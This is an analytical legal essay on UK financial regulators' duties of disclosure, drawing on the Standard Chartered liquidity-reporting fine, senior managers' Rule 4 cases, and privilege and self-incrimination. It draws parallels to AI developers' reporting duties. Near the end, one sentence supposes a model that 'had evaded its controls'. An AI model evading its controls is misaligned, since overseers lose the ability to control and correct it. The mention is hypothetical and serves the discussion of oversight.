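| Error | Cause | Size | Position in the returns | Date found | Date the PRA was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left out some currency swaps due to settle later | $1.8 billion | Too weak | 7 March 2018 | Not told at the time |
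| 2 | Treated secured borrowing with no fixed end date as if it would last longer | $10 billion | Too strong | 15 May 2018 | 29 May 2018 |
| 3 | Counted securities already pledged against borrowing | $3.3 billion | Too strong | By 23 July 2018, when the bank finished its review | 30 July 2018 |
| 4 | Counted clients' collateral but not the need to return it | $7.9 billion | Too strong | 28 November 2018 | 1 April 2019 |
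| 5 | Valued some American mortgage securities without the required discount | About $2.5 billion | Too strong | 28 May 2019 | 3 June 2019 |

The third error is described as an understatement in an annex to the notice but as an overstatement in the main text. The main text must be right, because counting pledged securities as free makes a bank look stronger. Only the fourth and fifth errors took the bank below 91 days.

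The bank did not test its controls over these returns. It classed them as "non-priority", and its staff generally expected the regulator to abolish them. Staff found at least three of the errors by comparing two sets of figures that should have been consistent.

The London team responsible for the returns had about six people. Two left in mid-2018, and the bank could not find qualified replacements. In early November, about three weeks before the fourth error was discovered, the team warned senior finance staff that the shortage could lead to incorrect or late returns.

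The same team decided how to classify each error. A committee would consider whether to tell more senior people about an error logged as an "operational risk event", but would not see one logged as an "issue". The team logged the first three errors as issues, so senior management did not hear about them. This arrangement was poor because it let a team decide whether its superiors learned of faults in its own work.

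### Four months of investigation

On 28 November 2018 treasury staff noticed that a new internal measure showed a smaller dollar surplus than Gap 2, although Gap 2 was more cautious and should have shown the smaller surplus. They first assumed that the new measure was wrong. The next day they found a positive figure of about $10 billion in a liabilities line that should only have been zero or negative. The figure came from an account for clients' collateral at the London Clearing House, which the returns should have left out.

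By early December the treasury staff and the reporting team had each concluded that the error, if real, overstated the bank's dollars. On 14 February 2019 the reporting team confirmed it and put the net effect at $8 billion. From 7 December until 1 April, treasury staff kept attending fortnightly liquidity meetings with the PRA, where the bank typically gave its latest survival period and lowest surplus. Those who knew about the error did not think to mention it. The PRA found that the bank had unintentionally created a misleading impression.

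The bank waited to tell the PRA until it had finished a wider review. Soon after finding the problem, it had decided to check the same reporting system for other errors so that it could give the PRA accurate figures. It also used the review to update its assumptions about how readily clients would withdraw their deposits. Staff understood that they should report confirmed errors, but the bank had no written policy on suspected ones. The review, which was short-staffed, finished on 29 March, and the bank told the PRA on 1 April.

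The PRA accepted that firms will want to investigate a suspected error, but not that they can withhold information for lengthy periods until they finish. Supervisors first needed to know that the figures might be wrong, and the bank could have explained the cause later. Supervisors would also reasonably have expected to hear about "the fact of an investigation into a material error". The PRA considered the delay particularly serious because the suspected error was big enough to put the bank below 91 days, and because three other errors had come to light in the previous nine months.

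The review's results support the PRA's view. The error turned out to be $7.9 billion, not far from the $10 billion that staff had noticed on the second day. The new deposit assumptions reduced the overall overstatement to $4.6 billion, but that was a separate correction. The bank found the fifth error two months later, so even that figure was not final, and a firm that waits for a final figure before reporting may wait indefinitely.

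A bank need not call its supervisors the moment a number looks odd. The second error was as large as the fourth first appeared to be, and the bank reviewed it for ten days and told the PRA four days after that. The PRA did not treat this as a breach of Fundamental Rule 7. The notice doesn't specify how many days are acceptable. The meeting on 7 December seems a fair deadline for reporting the fourth error, because by then the bank knew the error's likely direction and size and where in the return it lay.

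The PRA was arguably lenient about the first error, which the bank did not report because its true position was stronger than the returns had shown. An error that understates a bank's position still suggests that the system producing the figures is unreliable.

Waiting to report is even riskier when the investigation is poor. In October 2019 the PRA asked HSBC Bank how it was treating one client's accounts in the records used to compensate depositors if a bank fails. HSBC Bank promised to look into that client and, as required, others. Within weeks, staff suspected a wider problem. An informal working group then wrongly concluded that the records were correct. The bank did not tell the PRA about the staff's suspicions or the group's conclusion.

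An internal email confirmed in January 2021 that HSBC Bank was in breach of the rules, but the bank did not alert the PRA until April. In its 2024 notice to HSBC, the PRA found that the bank had breached Fundamental Rule 7 for more than 14 months. The PRA also told firms not to wait to report a problem until they have finished investigating it or tried to fix it. Had HSBC Bank shared its staff's doubts in 2019, supervisors might have questioned the reassuring answer.

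### The back-test and the fine

At the PRA's request, Standard Chartered recalculated the measure for the 413 days that the fourth and fifth errors had affected, from 27 April 2018, when the fourth error first had an effect, until the PRA withdrew its expectation. The corrected measure was below 91 days on about 40 of those days. On four occasions the bank's dollars would have lasted fewer than ten days.

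A remark at the December meeting would have warned supervisors before nearly all of the shortfalls. Before it found the fifth error, the bank calculated that it had fallen short on three days in November and December 2018 and on 17 days in the first quarter of 2019. At least 17 of those 20 days came after staff first suspected the problem. The lowest point in that calculation was 27 February 2019, when the dollars would have lasted 13 days. The reporting team had confirmed the error 13 days earlier.

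The PRA fined the bank under Fundamental Rule 7 for its silence about the fourth error, and under Fundamental Rule 6, which requires a firm to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively, for its weak controls. Annex C of the notice calculates the penalty in five steps:

1. The PRA found no measurable profit from the breaches to confiscate, so it started at zero.
2. It set £70 million for the seriousness of the breaches. Revenue can be a guide at this step, but the group's operating income was about $14.8 billion in 2018, and the PRA thought a percentage of the group's or the bank's revenue would be disproportionate.
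3. It took off 5% after considering aggravating and mitigating factors, which left £66.5 million. In the bank's favour, it had found and corrected all the errors itself and had cooperated fully.
4. It added nothing for deterrence.
5. It took off 30% because the bank settled early, which left £46.55 million.

The PRA (2021) called this its highest ever fine in a case it had brought alone. It set the £70 million by judgement, as a single figure for both breaches, so other banks cannot tell how much of it was for the four months of silence. A separate figure would have given them a clearer reason to report early, especially since the PRA was punishing Standard Chartered partly for errors the bank had found itself.

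### When the form itself is wrong

The PRA had designed its data collection specifically for the risk it was worried about. It received detailed returns every day, but for months they were wrong, and the false figures looked like ordinary ones. To learn that the returns were unreliable, supervisors needed the bank to tell them without being asked. The PRA relied on the bank's open-ended duty to inform it when it punished the bank for not doing so.

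The narrower duty to correct information given to a regulator also covered the fourth error. Under rule 6.3 of the PRA's Notifications Part, in force since 2014, this duty applies even when the information only "may have been" inaccurate, and the firm can send the correct figures later if it does not yet have them. The FCA's *SUP 15.6 Inaccurate, false or misleading information* contains a matching rule. The PRA's notice does not cite rule 6.3, but the rule could have required the bank to report the error even without an open-ended duty. A legislature that prefers a fixed list of triggers could include the duty to correct information.

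The open-ended duty reaches further because it doesn't depend on specific information being wrong. The reporting team's warning in early November was about returns it had not yet sent, so rule 6.3 would not have covered it. Supervisors relying on those returns every day would probably have wanted to know that the people preparing them expected mistakes. The open-ended duty is also easier to meet quickly because, as with Principle 11, a notification made solely under Fundamental Rule 7 can be oral. The bank could have first warned supervisors at a meeting.

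Regulators can also check data for themselves. Two years before the fine, Breeden and Bailey (2019) wrote to bank chief executives on behalf of the PRA, in *Reliability of regulatory returns*, telling firms to be ready to give details of material reporting errors if asked. The PRA then commissioned outside reviews of banks' returns. Bailey and Jackson (2021), in *Thematic findings on the reliability of regulatory reporting*, said that multiple firms had taken less care over their returns than over the financial reports they gave the market, so the problem was not confined to Standard Chartered.

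The PRA's *Future banking data* (2026) describes how supervisors also use the information that banks produce for their own managers. At Standard Chartered, that information might have revealed the fourth error, because the bank's internal measure differed from the one it was reporting. An automatic check for positive numbers in that line of liabilities might also have caught it.

A law that required AI developers to file a figure such as Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads would have the same weakness. If the model that rated the work had a flaw, the company could file a complete report on time with the wrong figure, and officials without access to its internal records would be unlikely to notice. The law would at least need to require developers to warn officials when a figure may be wrong, which California's law does not require even for incident reports.

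### The cost of an early warning

An early warning would have taken up some staff time at Standard Chartered, because supervisors would have asked questions that a stretched team could not yet answer. They might also have asked the bank to hold more dollars until it knew whether the error was real, which could have been an unnecessary expense if there was no error. Repeated false alarms could also make supervisors doubt a bank's competence.

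If firms reported suspected errors before confirming them, regulators would spend time on some that turn out to be harmless, especially if every firm reported every doubt. They might also act on a bad estimate. In April 2021 an internal note at HSBC Bank estimated that its records had left out £112 billion of deposits. The bank's report to the PRA that June put the figure at about £6.5 billion, and later investigations found more. Both documents put the share left out at 99% by value, so the bank could have given a reliable description of the problem well before it had a reliable total.

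When HSBC Bank first warned the PRA in April 2021, its representatives gave little detail. They said they did not know how material the problem was, but were working to find out and wanted to give early notice. Standard Chartered could have said more in December 2018, because it already knew the likely size and direction of its suspected error.

The formula used for Prudential's bid also favours early notice here. Standard Chartered was already meeting its supervisors, so mentioning the suspected error would have taken little effort. The benefit would have been large because the PRA was relying on the figure. Staff should have mentioned the error even if they had thought it was probably a false alarm.

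This reasoning does not require a bank to report every anomaly. The PRA asks for prompt notice of "material" issues with liquidity returns. A reporting team can judge materiality by asking how large the error would be if it were real, whether supervisors are relying on the figure, and whether correcting it could take the firm below a limit.

The PRA also expects everyone who deals with it to disclose what it would reasonably want to know, even if the firm has made a particular team responsible for notifications. This is in some tension with the FCA's suggestion that firms consider controlling who may notify it. A bank can satisfy both if staff who present figures to a regulator first ask the reporting team whether any of the figures are under investigation and, if so, agree with the team what to say.

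## Making named individuals responsible for disclosure

Companies paid nearly all the fines in the Prudential, Goldman Sachs, Mitsubishi and Standard Chartered cases, although individuals had stayed silent or failed to pass on information. UK rules also give senior people their own duty to disclose, and regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry for breaching it.

### The Senior Managers Regime

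Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began on 7 March 2016, a firm needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to one of its most senior jobs, such as chief executive, executive director or head of compliance oversight. According to the FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules*, a statement of responsibilities sets out each approved manager's role and what they are responsible for. A regulator investigating a failure can therefore start by using this statement to identify the person in charge.

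The regime also has conduct rules, some of which require staff generally to act with integrity and to be open and cooperative with regulators. The FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* (2016) sets out four more for senior managers. The first three require managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, to keep it within the rules, and to delegate to suitable people and oversee them. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 requires managers to "disclose appropriately any information of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice".

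Rule 4 applies the test in Principle 11 to individuals. The FSA could censure Prudential's chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, for being knowingly concerned in a breach only because the firm had committed one, whereas a case under Rule 4 is about the manager's own failure. The rule applies even if the regulator has not asked for anything, as the PRA (2018) confirmed. Since July 2017 it has also covered non-executive directors who do not need a regulator's approval, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA fines former notified non-executive director of Wyelands Bank* (2025).

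Rule 4 replaced part of Statement of Principle 4, which applied to approved persons under the previous regime. That statement put cooperation and disclosure in one sentence, as Principle 11 does. The current rules separate them, so junior staff must cooperate with regulators but have no duty under Rule 4 to volunteer information. The PRA reasoned that senior people see more of the information that matters to a regulator and are better at recognising it.

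### Passing the matter to the right person

Most senior managers do not have to contact the regulator themselves. Under the code that accompanied Statement of Principle 4, which the PRA's notice to Takami Onodera quotes, they were to report significant information promptly through their firm's internal procedures, or directly to the regulator if the firm had none. Only the people responsible for the firm's notifications had to contact the regulator. But if a manager tried to influence the decision against reporting, for example by pressing the compliance department to stay silent, the regulator would treat him as one of the people responsible for that decision.

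Managers are not liable for every item they fail to pass on. Under its guidance on Rule 4, the FCA considers whether the manager could reasonably have assumed that the information would matter to the regulator, and whether any decision not to report it followed reasonable enquiry and analysis.

Onodera was a non-executive director of Mitsubishi's London securities firm. Akira Kamiya, the "Mr B" of the PRA's case against the firm, was its chair. On 6 October 2014 Onodera learned that the DFS, the New York regulator, had asked the group's bank to take internal disciplinary action and had named ten people, including Kamiya. Nobody knew whether Kamiya would face any action. Two weeks later Onodera attended a meeting where the PRA heard that Kamiya would retire in early 2015 because of the group's age limit.

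On 11 November Onodera told an executive responsible for PRA notifications that Kamiya might have to retire sooner because of an American regulatory matter. The PRA decided this was too vague to meet Onodera's duty, since he knew far more. The executive then consulted the firm's UK adviser, whose response supports the PRA's view. The adviser recommended contacting the PRA as soon as possible but thought the firm lacked enough information to do so effectively.

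The PRA also rejected the idea that a manager must wait until a risk reaches a particular probability before reporting it. It did not accept the group's instructions as an excuse either. A senior executive in Tokyo had told Onodera that the group would notify the PRA and that he should not act, but the PRA replied that he was personally responsible for reporting within the London firm.

The finding against Onodera seems harsh for the last few days. On 15 November the UK adviser, by then fully briefed, recommended telling the PRA only after the DFS had published its settlement, and Onodera followed that advice. The case against him is much stronger for October, when he had not yet heard of any secrecy restriction and did not consider whether the PRA should know.

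Kamiya's breach was shorter. He learned on 6 November that the DFS might restrict his banking work in the United States, and the PRA heard about it on 18 November. In between, he told several colleagues only that he might have to retire early. According to the PRA's notice, he should have explained the matter to the people who handled notifications or, failing that, told the PRA himself. He had misread American legal advice as a strong warning against consulting the UK adviser. He resigned two days after the news came out.

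The PRA set each penalty at 10% of the man's income in the previous tax year and took off 30% for early settlement, leaving £22,700 for Kamiya and £14,945 for Onodera. Both men paid the same share of their income, less than four weeks' pay, although Onodera had stayed silent for six weeks and Kamiya for 12 days.

### Carlos Fuenmayor and the frozen accounts

Carlos Fuenmayor is chief executive and sole shareholder of BancTrust, a small London investment bank. The FCA decided to fine him £99,600 for failing to disclose three matters (*Decision Notice*, 16 April 2026). He has taken the case to the Upper Tribunal, so the findings are provisional, as the FCA acknowledged when it announced the fine.

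Two of the matters arose in the United States. In December 2017 FINRA wrote that it was investigating Fuenmayor for helping to run a securities firm without the required registration. In June 2019 it suspended him for 15 months and fined him $20,000. He reviewed three applications that BancTrust sent to the FCA during 2018 and 2019, and none mentioned FINRA. One contained the answer "No" to a question about whether any regulator had ever investigated him. He reported the sanction in December 2021, four months after BancTrust's trading partners began asking about it.

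The third matter was a November 2019 decision by Venezuela's financial intelligence unit to freeze Fuenmayor's local bank accounts, along with those of his Venezuelan companies and their directors. BancTrust's head of compliance included the freeze in the draft December 2021 notification, but Fuenmayor took it out. In a recorded call, he said that reporting it would give "fuel to the smear job" against him, which he thought the authorities had begun because BancTrust had sponsored a human rights event in London.

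The FCA learned of the freeze on 5 January 2023 from a Spanish-language press article it found in a routine search of public sources. It asked BancTrust about the article, and the firm's reply, which Fuenmayor had helped draft, called the article inaccurate and did not mention the freeze. BancTrust confirmed the freeze on 1 March, after the FCA asked specifically about the accounts.

Fuenmayor argues that the rule covers only what the FCA is reasonably entitled to expect. The UK did not recognise the Venezuelan government, so in his view the FCA could not lawfully give that government's actions any weight, and information it could not use could not be material. The FCA answered that he could have reported the freeze with his explanation, and that it is for the FCA to decide how material a matter is.

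That second answer goes too far. If only the regulator can judge materiality, a manager has to report anything the regulator might care about. But under the FCA's own guidance, the test is what the manager could reasonably have assumed. The notice contains better grounds. The freeze had temporarily stopped BancTrust clearing trades on the Venezuelan stock exchange. Fuenmayor also had a personal interest in staying silent, and he overruled the one person whose job was to advise him on the question.

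For most of the period, Fuenmayor was both BancTrust's chief executive and its approved manager for compliance oversight, so the usual internal step of referring the matter to the compliance manager was useless. A firm like this needs someone else with the authority to notify the regulator over the chief executive's objection.

The FCA found negligence, not a lack of integrity. It calculates the penalty as 10% of his income over the whole period of the breach, about five years, which comes to roughly six months' pay. Under this method, unlike the PRA's, the penalty increases the longer a person fails to disclose.

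### Jes Staley and the Upper Tribunal

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. Barclays later sent the FCA a letter, which Staley had approved, claiming that he was not close to Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, and had lost contact with him well before joining the bank. Emails that the FCA (2025) obtained showed that Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends and had been in touch with him in the days before Barclays announced the appointment.

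On 26 June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the FCA's ban on Staley holding senior management roles. It cut the proposed fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had by then refused him deferred shares he might otherwise have received, not because the Tribunal took a milder view of his conduct.

The Tribunal found breaches of three rules: integrity, openness and cooperation, and Rule 4. The integrity finding depended on Staley's state of mind. He knew the letter was inaccurate and was reckless about misleading the FCA. The Rule 4 test, by contrast, is objective, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor*, which discusses both cases. The Tribunal stressed that the regulator must be able to rely on openness, and called integrity, constant openness and good judgement "fundamental requirements of senior managers", as 4 Stone Buildings'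 *Staley v FCA* reports.

A careless manager can therefore breach Rule 4 without lacking integrity. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, a senior manager at the payments company Wise, £350,000 on that basis. For more than seven months he had not reported that the UK tax authority had penalised him for deliberately failing to declare and pay tax on a sale of shares. The FCA learned of the penalty through a media enquiry. Käärmann settled, so no court tested the finding. Staley's case is also a poor test of carelessness, because the same false statements broke all three rules. If Fuenmayor's case reaches judgment, it should be a better test of Rule 4 on its own.

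### What changed in 2026

The wording of Rule 4 has not changed since 2016, but the FCA added guidance in March 2026 that took effect on 1 September. According to Stephenson Harwood, the guidance makes clear that managers must disclose matters from their private lives that are material to their fitness for the job. The FCA also lists seriously disadvantaging a colleague for complying with Rule 4 as an example of breaching the integrity rule. This protection matters most to people in the position of BancTrust's head of compliance, whose employer was the subject of the notification.

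Other changes lighten the regime. The *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* describes higher thresholds for "Enhanced" status, which carries the most demanding requirements for FCA-only firms. It also describes the removal of some overlapping roles from the certification system, under which firms themselves vouch for the fitness of staff below the top level. The FCA is working on simpler forms too. Fuenmayor blamed a badly designed form for part of his failure, although its guidance notes stated that it covered overseas regulators.

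### Does personal liability bring more disclosure?

A personal duty gives an individual much more reason to speak up when colleagues want to wait than a fine on the company does. Onodera's conduct offers slight support for this. He arranged UK advice about notification after his superiors had stressed the need for secrecy, possibly out of concern for his own obligations, though the PRA's notice does not establish his motive.

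The published cases show where the duty has failed, but they cannot be used to measure its effect, because a manager who reports on time does not appear in a notice.

| Person | Undisclosed matter | How the regulator learned of it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiya | Possible restrictions on his US banking work | A call from the two Mitsubishi firms, after the DFS had announced them | £22,700 |
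| Onodera | The DFS case and what it might mean for Kamiya | The same call | £14,945 |
| Käärmann | A tax penalty for deliberate default | A media enquiry | £350,000 |
| Staley | How close he was to Epstein, and until when | Emails it obtained | £1.1 million and a ban |
| Fuenmayor | FINRA's investigation and sanction | His own notification, about four years late | £99,600 for all three matters, under appeal |
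| Fuenmayor | The frozen accounts | A press article | Included above |

Every case concerned a senior manager's personal standing, and in all but Onodera's, the person who stayed silent was that manager. These are the hardest disclosures to obtain, because a manager who is honest may lose his job. A fine of a few weeks' pay is a weak incentive by comparison, and even heavier penalties do not always work. The regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, and he later approved the letter about Epstein.

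One objection is that personal liability encourages managers to report too much. A manager who stays silent risks a fine, while the regulator does most of the work of reading an unnecessary notification. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises managers to err on the side of disclosure. Reporting internally limits the problem, because a worried manager can pass everything to the compliance team, which then decides what the regulator needs.

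The more serious danger is that managers will prefer not to know. Kamiya's breach began only when a colleague told him about the possible restrictions. The PRA noted that his superiors in Tokyo appeared to have deliberately kept information from him, and took this into account when setting his penalty. Managers cannot disclose what they do not know, so the group could have protected him further by keeping more from him.

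Other rules partly close this gap. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their business, which is difficult without asking questions. In 2025 the PRA fined a former non-executive director of Wyelands Bank £72,000 for lack of care, partly because he had not made enough enquiries about matters that affected the bank's compliance. But A&O Shearman found that the FCA and PRA had acted against only four non-executive directors, so a director who avoids asking runs only a small risk of enforcement action.

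For an AI developer, a statement of responsibilities could be more useful than the threat of a fine. If a law made one executive responsible for knowing how the company uses its models in research, that executive could not easily claim ignorance when the work changed. Fines based on employment income would have little effect on a founder who takes a small salary and owns much of the company. Banning someone from running a developer would be a stronger sanction, but it would require a regulator that can approve and remove executives, and none of the four AI laws creates one.

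## Withholding privileged and self-incriminating material

UK law lets a firm withhold some material from its regulators, even under an open-ended duty to inform them. The main exception is legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers and some documents made for litigation. The law gives a firm much less protection if it wants to withhold facts because they would incriminate it.

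### What section 413 protects

Under section 413 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, nobody has to produce, disclose or allow inspection of "protected items". According to the government's explanatory notes, this limits every power in the Act. The FCA and PRA make their rules under the Act, so the exception also applies to Principle 11 and Fundamental Rule 7.

Protected items fall under two kinds of privilege. Legal advice privilege covers communications between a lawyer and a client in connection with legal advice. Litigation privilege covers communications made for actual or expected legal proceedings, including those with outsiders such as accountants and witnesses. A bank can't protect an old email by attaching it to a letter to its solicitor, because an attachment qualifies only if someone made it for one of these purposes. The section also doesn't protect anything a person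 holds with the intention of furthering a crime.

Facts are not protected items. If a bank's lawyers discover that staff forged signatures, the bank can withhold the lawyers' memo but must report the forgeries if the FCA would reasonably expect to know about them. When the FCA (2025) replaced its Enforcement Guide, it likewise said that firms don't have to share privileged reports or legal advice but keep their existing duty "to report facts or issues". The new guide applies to investigations that began on or after 3 June 2025 (Pygott, *The new FCA Enforcement Guide*).

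### Privilege in internal investigations

The leading case concerns ENRC, a mining group. In December 2010 a whistle-blower alleged corruption at its subsidiary in Kazakhstan, and ENRC hired lawyers to investigate, who made notes of 184 interviews. In August 2011 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes complex fraud and corruption, wrote to ENRC urging it to consider reporting itself. The two sides met repeatedly, and ENRC promised to be "full and frank". In 2013 the SFO opened a criminal investigation. It later asked the High Court to declare that the interview notes and other documents were not privileged, and mostly succeeded.

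In 2018 the Court of Appeal reversed most of that decision. Leveson, Vos and McCombe (2018), in *SFO v. ENRC*, held that litigation privilege covered the interview notes and the accountants' review. The privilege has two main conditions, and they disagreed with the High Court on both:

- The company must reasonably have legal proceedings in contemplation. The High Court judge thought ENRC knew too little about what had happened to expect a prosecution. The appeal judges replied that a large company often has to investigate before it can be certain, and that ENRC had good reason to expect a prosecution by August 2011 at the latest.
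- Dealing with those proceedings must be the dominant purpose of the document. The High Court judge thought ENRC mainly wanted to establish the facts and improve its compliance. The appeal judges thought that a company facing a clear threat of criminal investigation looks into such allegations mainly to avoid or resist prosecution.

The judges distinguished an older case, *Waugh v British Railways Board*, about a report on a fatal rail accident. The board wrote such reports after every accident, for safety as much as for litigation, so the report was not privileged. Much of a regulated firm's work is similar. A bank would have to check its returns for errors, or work out how many customers it overcharged, even if nobody threatened to sue. Litigation privilege is therefore unlikely to cover work that a firm does mainly to meet its reporting duties.

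Legal advice privilege is narrower for large companies than it may seem. In *Three Rivers (No 5)*, a 2003 ruling about the Bank of England, the Court of Appeal decided that only employees tasked with seeking and receiving legal advice count as the lawyer's client, which excludes ordinary employees whom the lawyers interview. Leveson and colleagues said this put large companies at a disadvantage and left English law out of step with other common-law countries, but that only the Supreme Court could change it.

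Picken (2026) also extended the privilege in *Aabar Holdings S.A.R.L. and others -v- Glencore Plc and others*, in which investors sought documents from the commodities company Glencore. He held that legal advice privilege can cover documents that pass only between members of the client group, if their dominant purpose is to seek legal advice. They qualify even if nobody intends to send them to a lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *High Court broadens scope of legal advice privilege*. CMS's *Legal advice privilege applies to internal client communications within a corporate group* notes that the ruling does not change the narrow definition of the client.

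If the ruling stands, regulators may find it harder to work out why a firm stayed silent, because privilege could cover managers' notes on what to ask their lawyers about a notification. Privilege would probably not cover records like Prudential's timetable for telling the FSA, which was mainly a business plan. The investors have permission to appeal, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Richard Hill KC and Gregory Denton-Cox continue to act for Glencore plc* (2026).

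### Reporting an investigation without the interview notes

Suppose the mid-sized bank with the payments fault gets an anonymous message from an employee, who alleges that loan officers have been inflating customers' incomes on application forms so that the loans pass the bank's affordability checks. The bank's solicitors advise that the FCA may take enforcement action and that prosecutions are a real possibility. The solicitors begin interviewing 30 employees.

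The bank calls its supervisors as soon as it finds the allegation credible, and tells them what the employee alleged and that it is investigating. It should not wait for the result, for the reasons the PRA gave in the Standard Chartered case. The FCA suggests that firms that have reported a problem consider discussing the scope of their investigation with its staff. Occasionally the FCA would rather a firm did not investigate at all, because interviews could alert suspects.

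Three weeks later the bank reports in a written notification that officers inflated incomes on 1,200 loans worth £9.6 million and that 340 of the borrowers are behind on their payments. It says it has reason to believe a regional manager told staff to inflate the figures, and that it has suspended the manager. The table shows how the bank should treat each kind of material.

| Material | Treatment | Reason |
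|---|---|---|
| Number and value of the loans, and the harm to borrowers | Report | Facts |
| The regional manager's apparent role | Report, in the bank's own words | A fact, though the bank learned it from privileged interviews |
| Loan files and staff emails | Hand over if the FCA requires them | Staff made them in the course of business |
| Compliance staff's list of loans to correct | Probably hand over if required | The bank needed it whether or not anyone took legal action |
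| Solicitors' notes of the 30 interviews | May withhold | Litigation privilege, if the bank reasonably expected proceedings and the interviews were mainly for them |
| Solicitors' advice on the likely penalty | May withhold | Legal advice privilege |

The manager's role is the hardest item, because the bank knows about it only from what employees told its solicitors. Section 413 seems to protect those conversations but not what the bank now knows, so a notification that left the manager out would probably be incomplete. A lawyer could argue that reporting his role reveals the content of the interviews, and the FCA's guide does not deal with this question directly. The bank need not reveal which employees accused him, and the FCA can interview the same people itself.

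### Limited waiver

The bank may still choose to give the FCA its solicitors' report. The FCA welcomes this and may take it into account when deciding whether and how to act. But if handing over the report ended the privilege altogether, borrowers suing the bank could demand a copy. A limited waiver avoids this by giving up privilege for the FCA's purposes while keeping it against everyone else. The FCA believes English law permits limited waivers, but warns that some other countries do not recognise them.

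The FCA accepts reports on this basis but will not agree that they are privileged. It also won't accept conditions on how it uses them, so the bank cannot offer a report to its supervisors on the condition that enforcement staff never rely on it. ENRC's lawyers asked the SFO for a similar promise in December 2012 and did not get one. The FCA must still by law keep the report confidential, and it normally lets a firm object before passing a report on. K&L Gates' *Key Takeaways From the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Revised Enforcement Guide* (2025) describes this part of the guide as a clarification, not a change of approach.

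The FCA also wants the evidence behind a report, including interview notes. It says reluctance to provide this evidence makes the report less useful and may lead it to make further enquiries. This is reasonable, because a report by the firm's own lawyers may leave out whatever hurts the firm most. But a firm that wants full credit for cooperating then has to hand over documents that section 413 allows it to withhold.

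### Whether privilege delays disclosure

Regulators and prosecutors complain that firms use privilege to delay. The ENRC case partly supports this complaint. The SFO first met the company in October 2011 but did not receive its lawyers' report on Kazakhstan until February 2013. The SFO had warned in June 2012 that it would take a very negative view of a stalled investigation. Even the judges who ruled for ENRC said it could be argued that there had been "prevarication and delay". The FCA complains more mildly that firms often disagree with it about which documents are privileged.

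Lawyers answer that companies would investigate less if they had to share what they found. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, intervened in the ENRC appeal, and the judges agreed that companies might be tempted "not to investigate at all" if prosecutors could obtain the results. To avoid delay, they said, the SFO should start its own investigation promptly once it is clear that a company is not reporting wholeheartedly. They added that a court asked to approve a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a prosecutor suspends charges on conditions, would consider whether the company had been willing to waive privilege.

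The prediction that companies would investigate less is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect. It is also less convincing for a bank than for ENRC. The SFO could only encourage ENRC to report itself, so ENRC might have been safer not knowing. A bank has a duty to report, and ignoring a credible allegation would weaken its position if the allegation turned out to be true. Protecting interview notes still makes sense, because employees may tell lawyers less if they expect a prosecutor to read the notes.

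Privilege is a poor excuse for reporting late, because a firm can report the facts without disclosing its lawyers' notes. Standard Chartered and Prudential delayed for reasons that had little to do with privilege, so abolishing it would not have prevented either delay.

### Self-incrimination in UK law

English law generally lets a company, like a person, refuse to answer questions if the answers could expose it to prosecution, but Parliament can override this right. In one case, Hertfordshire County Council used environmental law to demand information from Green Environmental Industries, a waste company, which refused to answer unless the council promised not to use the answers to prosecute it. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the company had to answer, and that a judge at any later trial could exclude the answers if using them would be unfair.

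No court seems to have decided whether a firm could refuse to make a Principle 11 notification because the notification would incriminate it. A refusal would probably fail, since the principle has no exception for incriminating facts and the rules already require firms to report their own breaches of the law. If firms could stay silent about criminal breaches, supervisors would hear about minor breaches but not the most serious ones.

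The Act gives some protection to people who answer questions under compulsion. Under section 174, in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, a statement that an FCA or PRA investigator required someone to make is admissible in most proceedings. But prosecutors generally cannot use it against the person who made it unless that person raises it first. The same limit applies when a regulator seeks to fine that person for insider dealing or market manipulation. Prosecutors can still use the statement in cases of lying to the regulator or perjury, and the FCA can rely on it when fining a firm for breaching Principle 11.

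Section 174 covers only statements that an appointed investigator requires, so it does not apply to a notification that a firm makes on its own initiative. A firm that waits for an investigator's questions therefore gets more protection from prosecution than one that calls its supervisors early, which gives firms a bad incentive to wait. A judge could still exclude an early notification as unfair evidence, but the firm cannot count on that. A legislature drafting an open-ended duty could remove the incentive by extending the same protection to notifications, though prosecutors would then lose some evidence.

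### American companies and the Fifth Amendment

The leading AI developers are mostly American, and American companies have less protection against self-incrimination. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot claim this right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally. A developer therefore could not refuse to notify a government on the grounds that the notification would incriminate the company, though it might raise free speech objections.

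A company's executives could claim the Fifth Amendment for themselves, so an American version of Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 would be hard to enforce when a manager's own conduct may be criminal. A duty on the company avoids most of this difficulty, because the company can choose someone who is not personally at risk to write the notification.

American law gives companies broader legal privilege than English law does. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, which *Three Rivers (No 5)* rules out in England. The Court also said that privilege does not protect the underlying facts. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in a case about the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root that an internal investigation can be privileged if getting legal advice was "one of the significant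 purposes". This applied even though regulations required the contractor to have a compliance programme.

Technical reports are easier to obtain. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers suing the bank, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. An AI developer's engineers would want to know why a model had evaded its controls whether or not anyone sued, so their analysis would probably not be privileged, even if lawyers had requested it.

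American developers would be worse off than UK banks on limited waiver, the principle that a firm can share privileged material with a regulator without waiving privilege against anyone else. Most federal appeals courts reject it, including the one that covers California, so a developer that gave a privileged report to a government agency could have to give it to private claimants as well. A federal statute gives banks this protection when they share privileged material with their supervisors, but no comparable federal statute covers AI developers.

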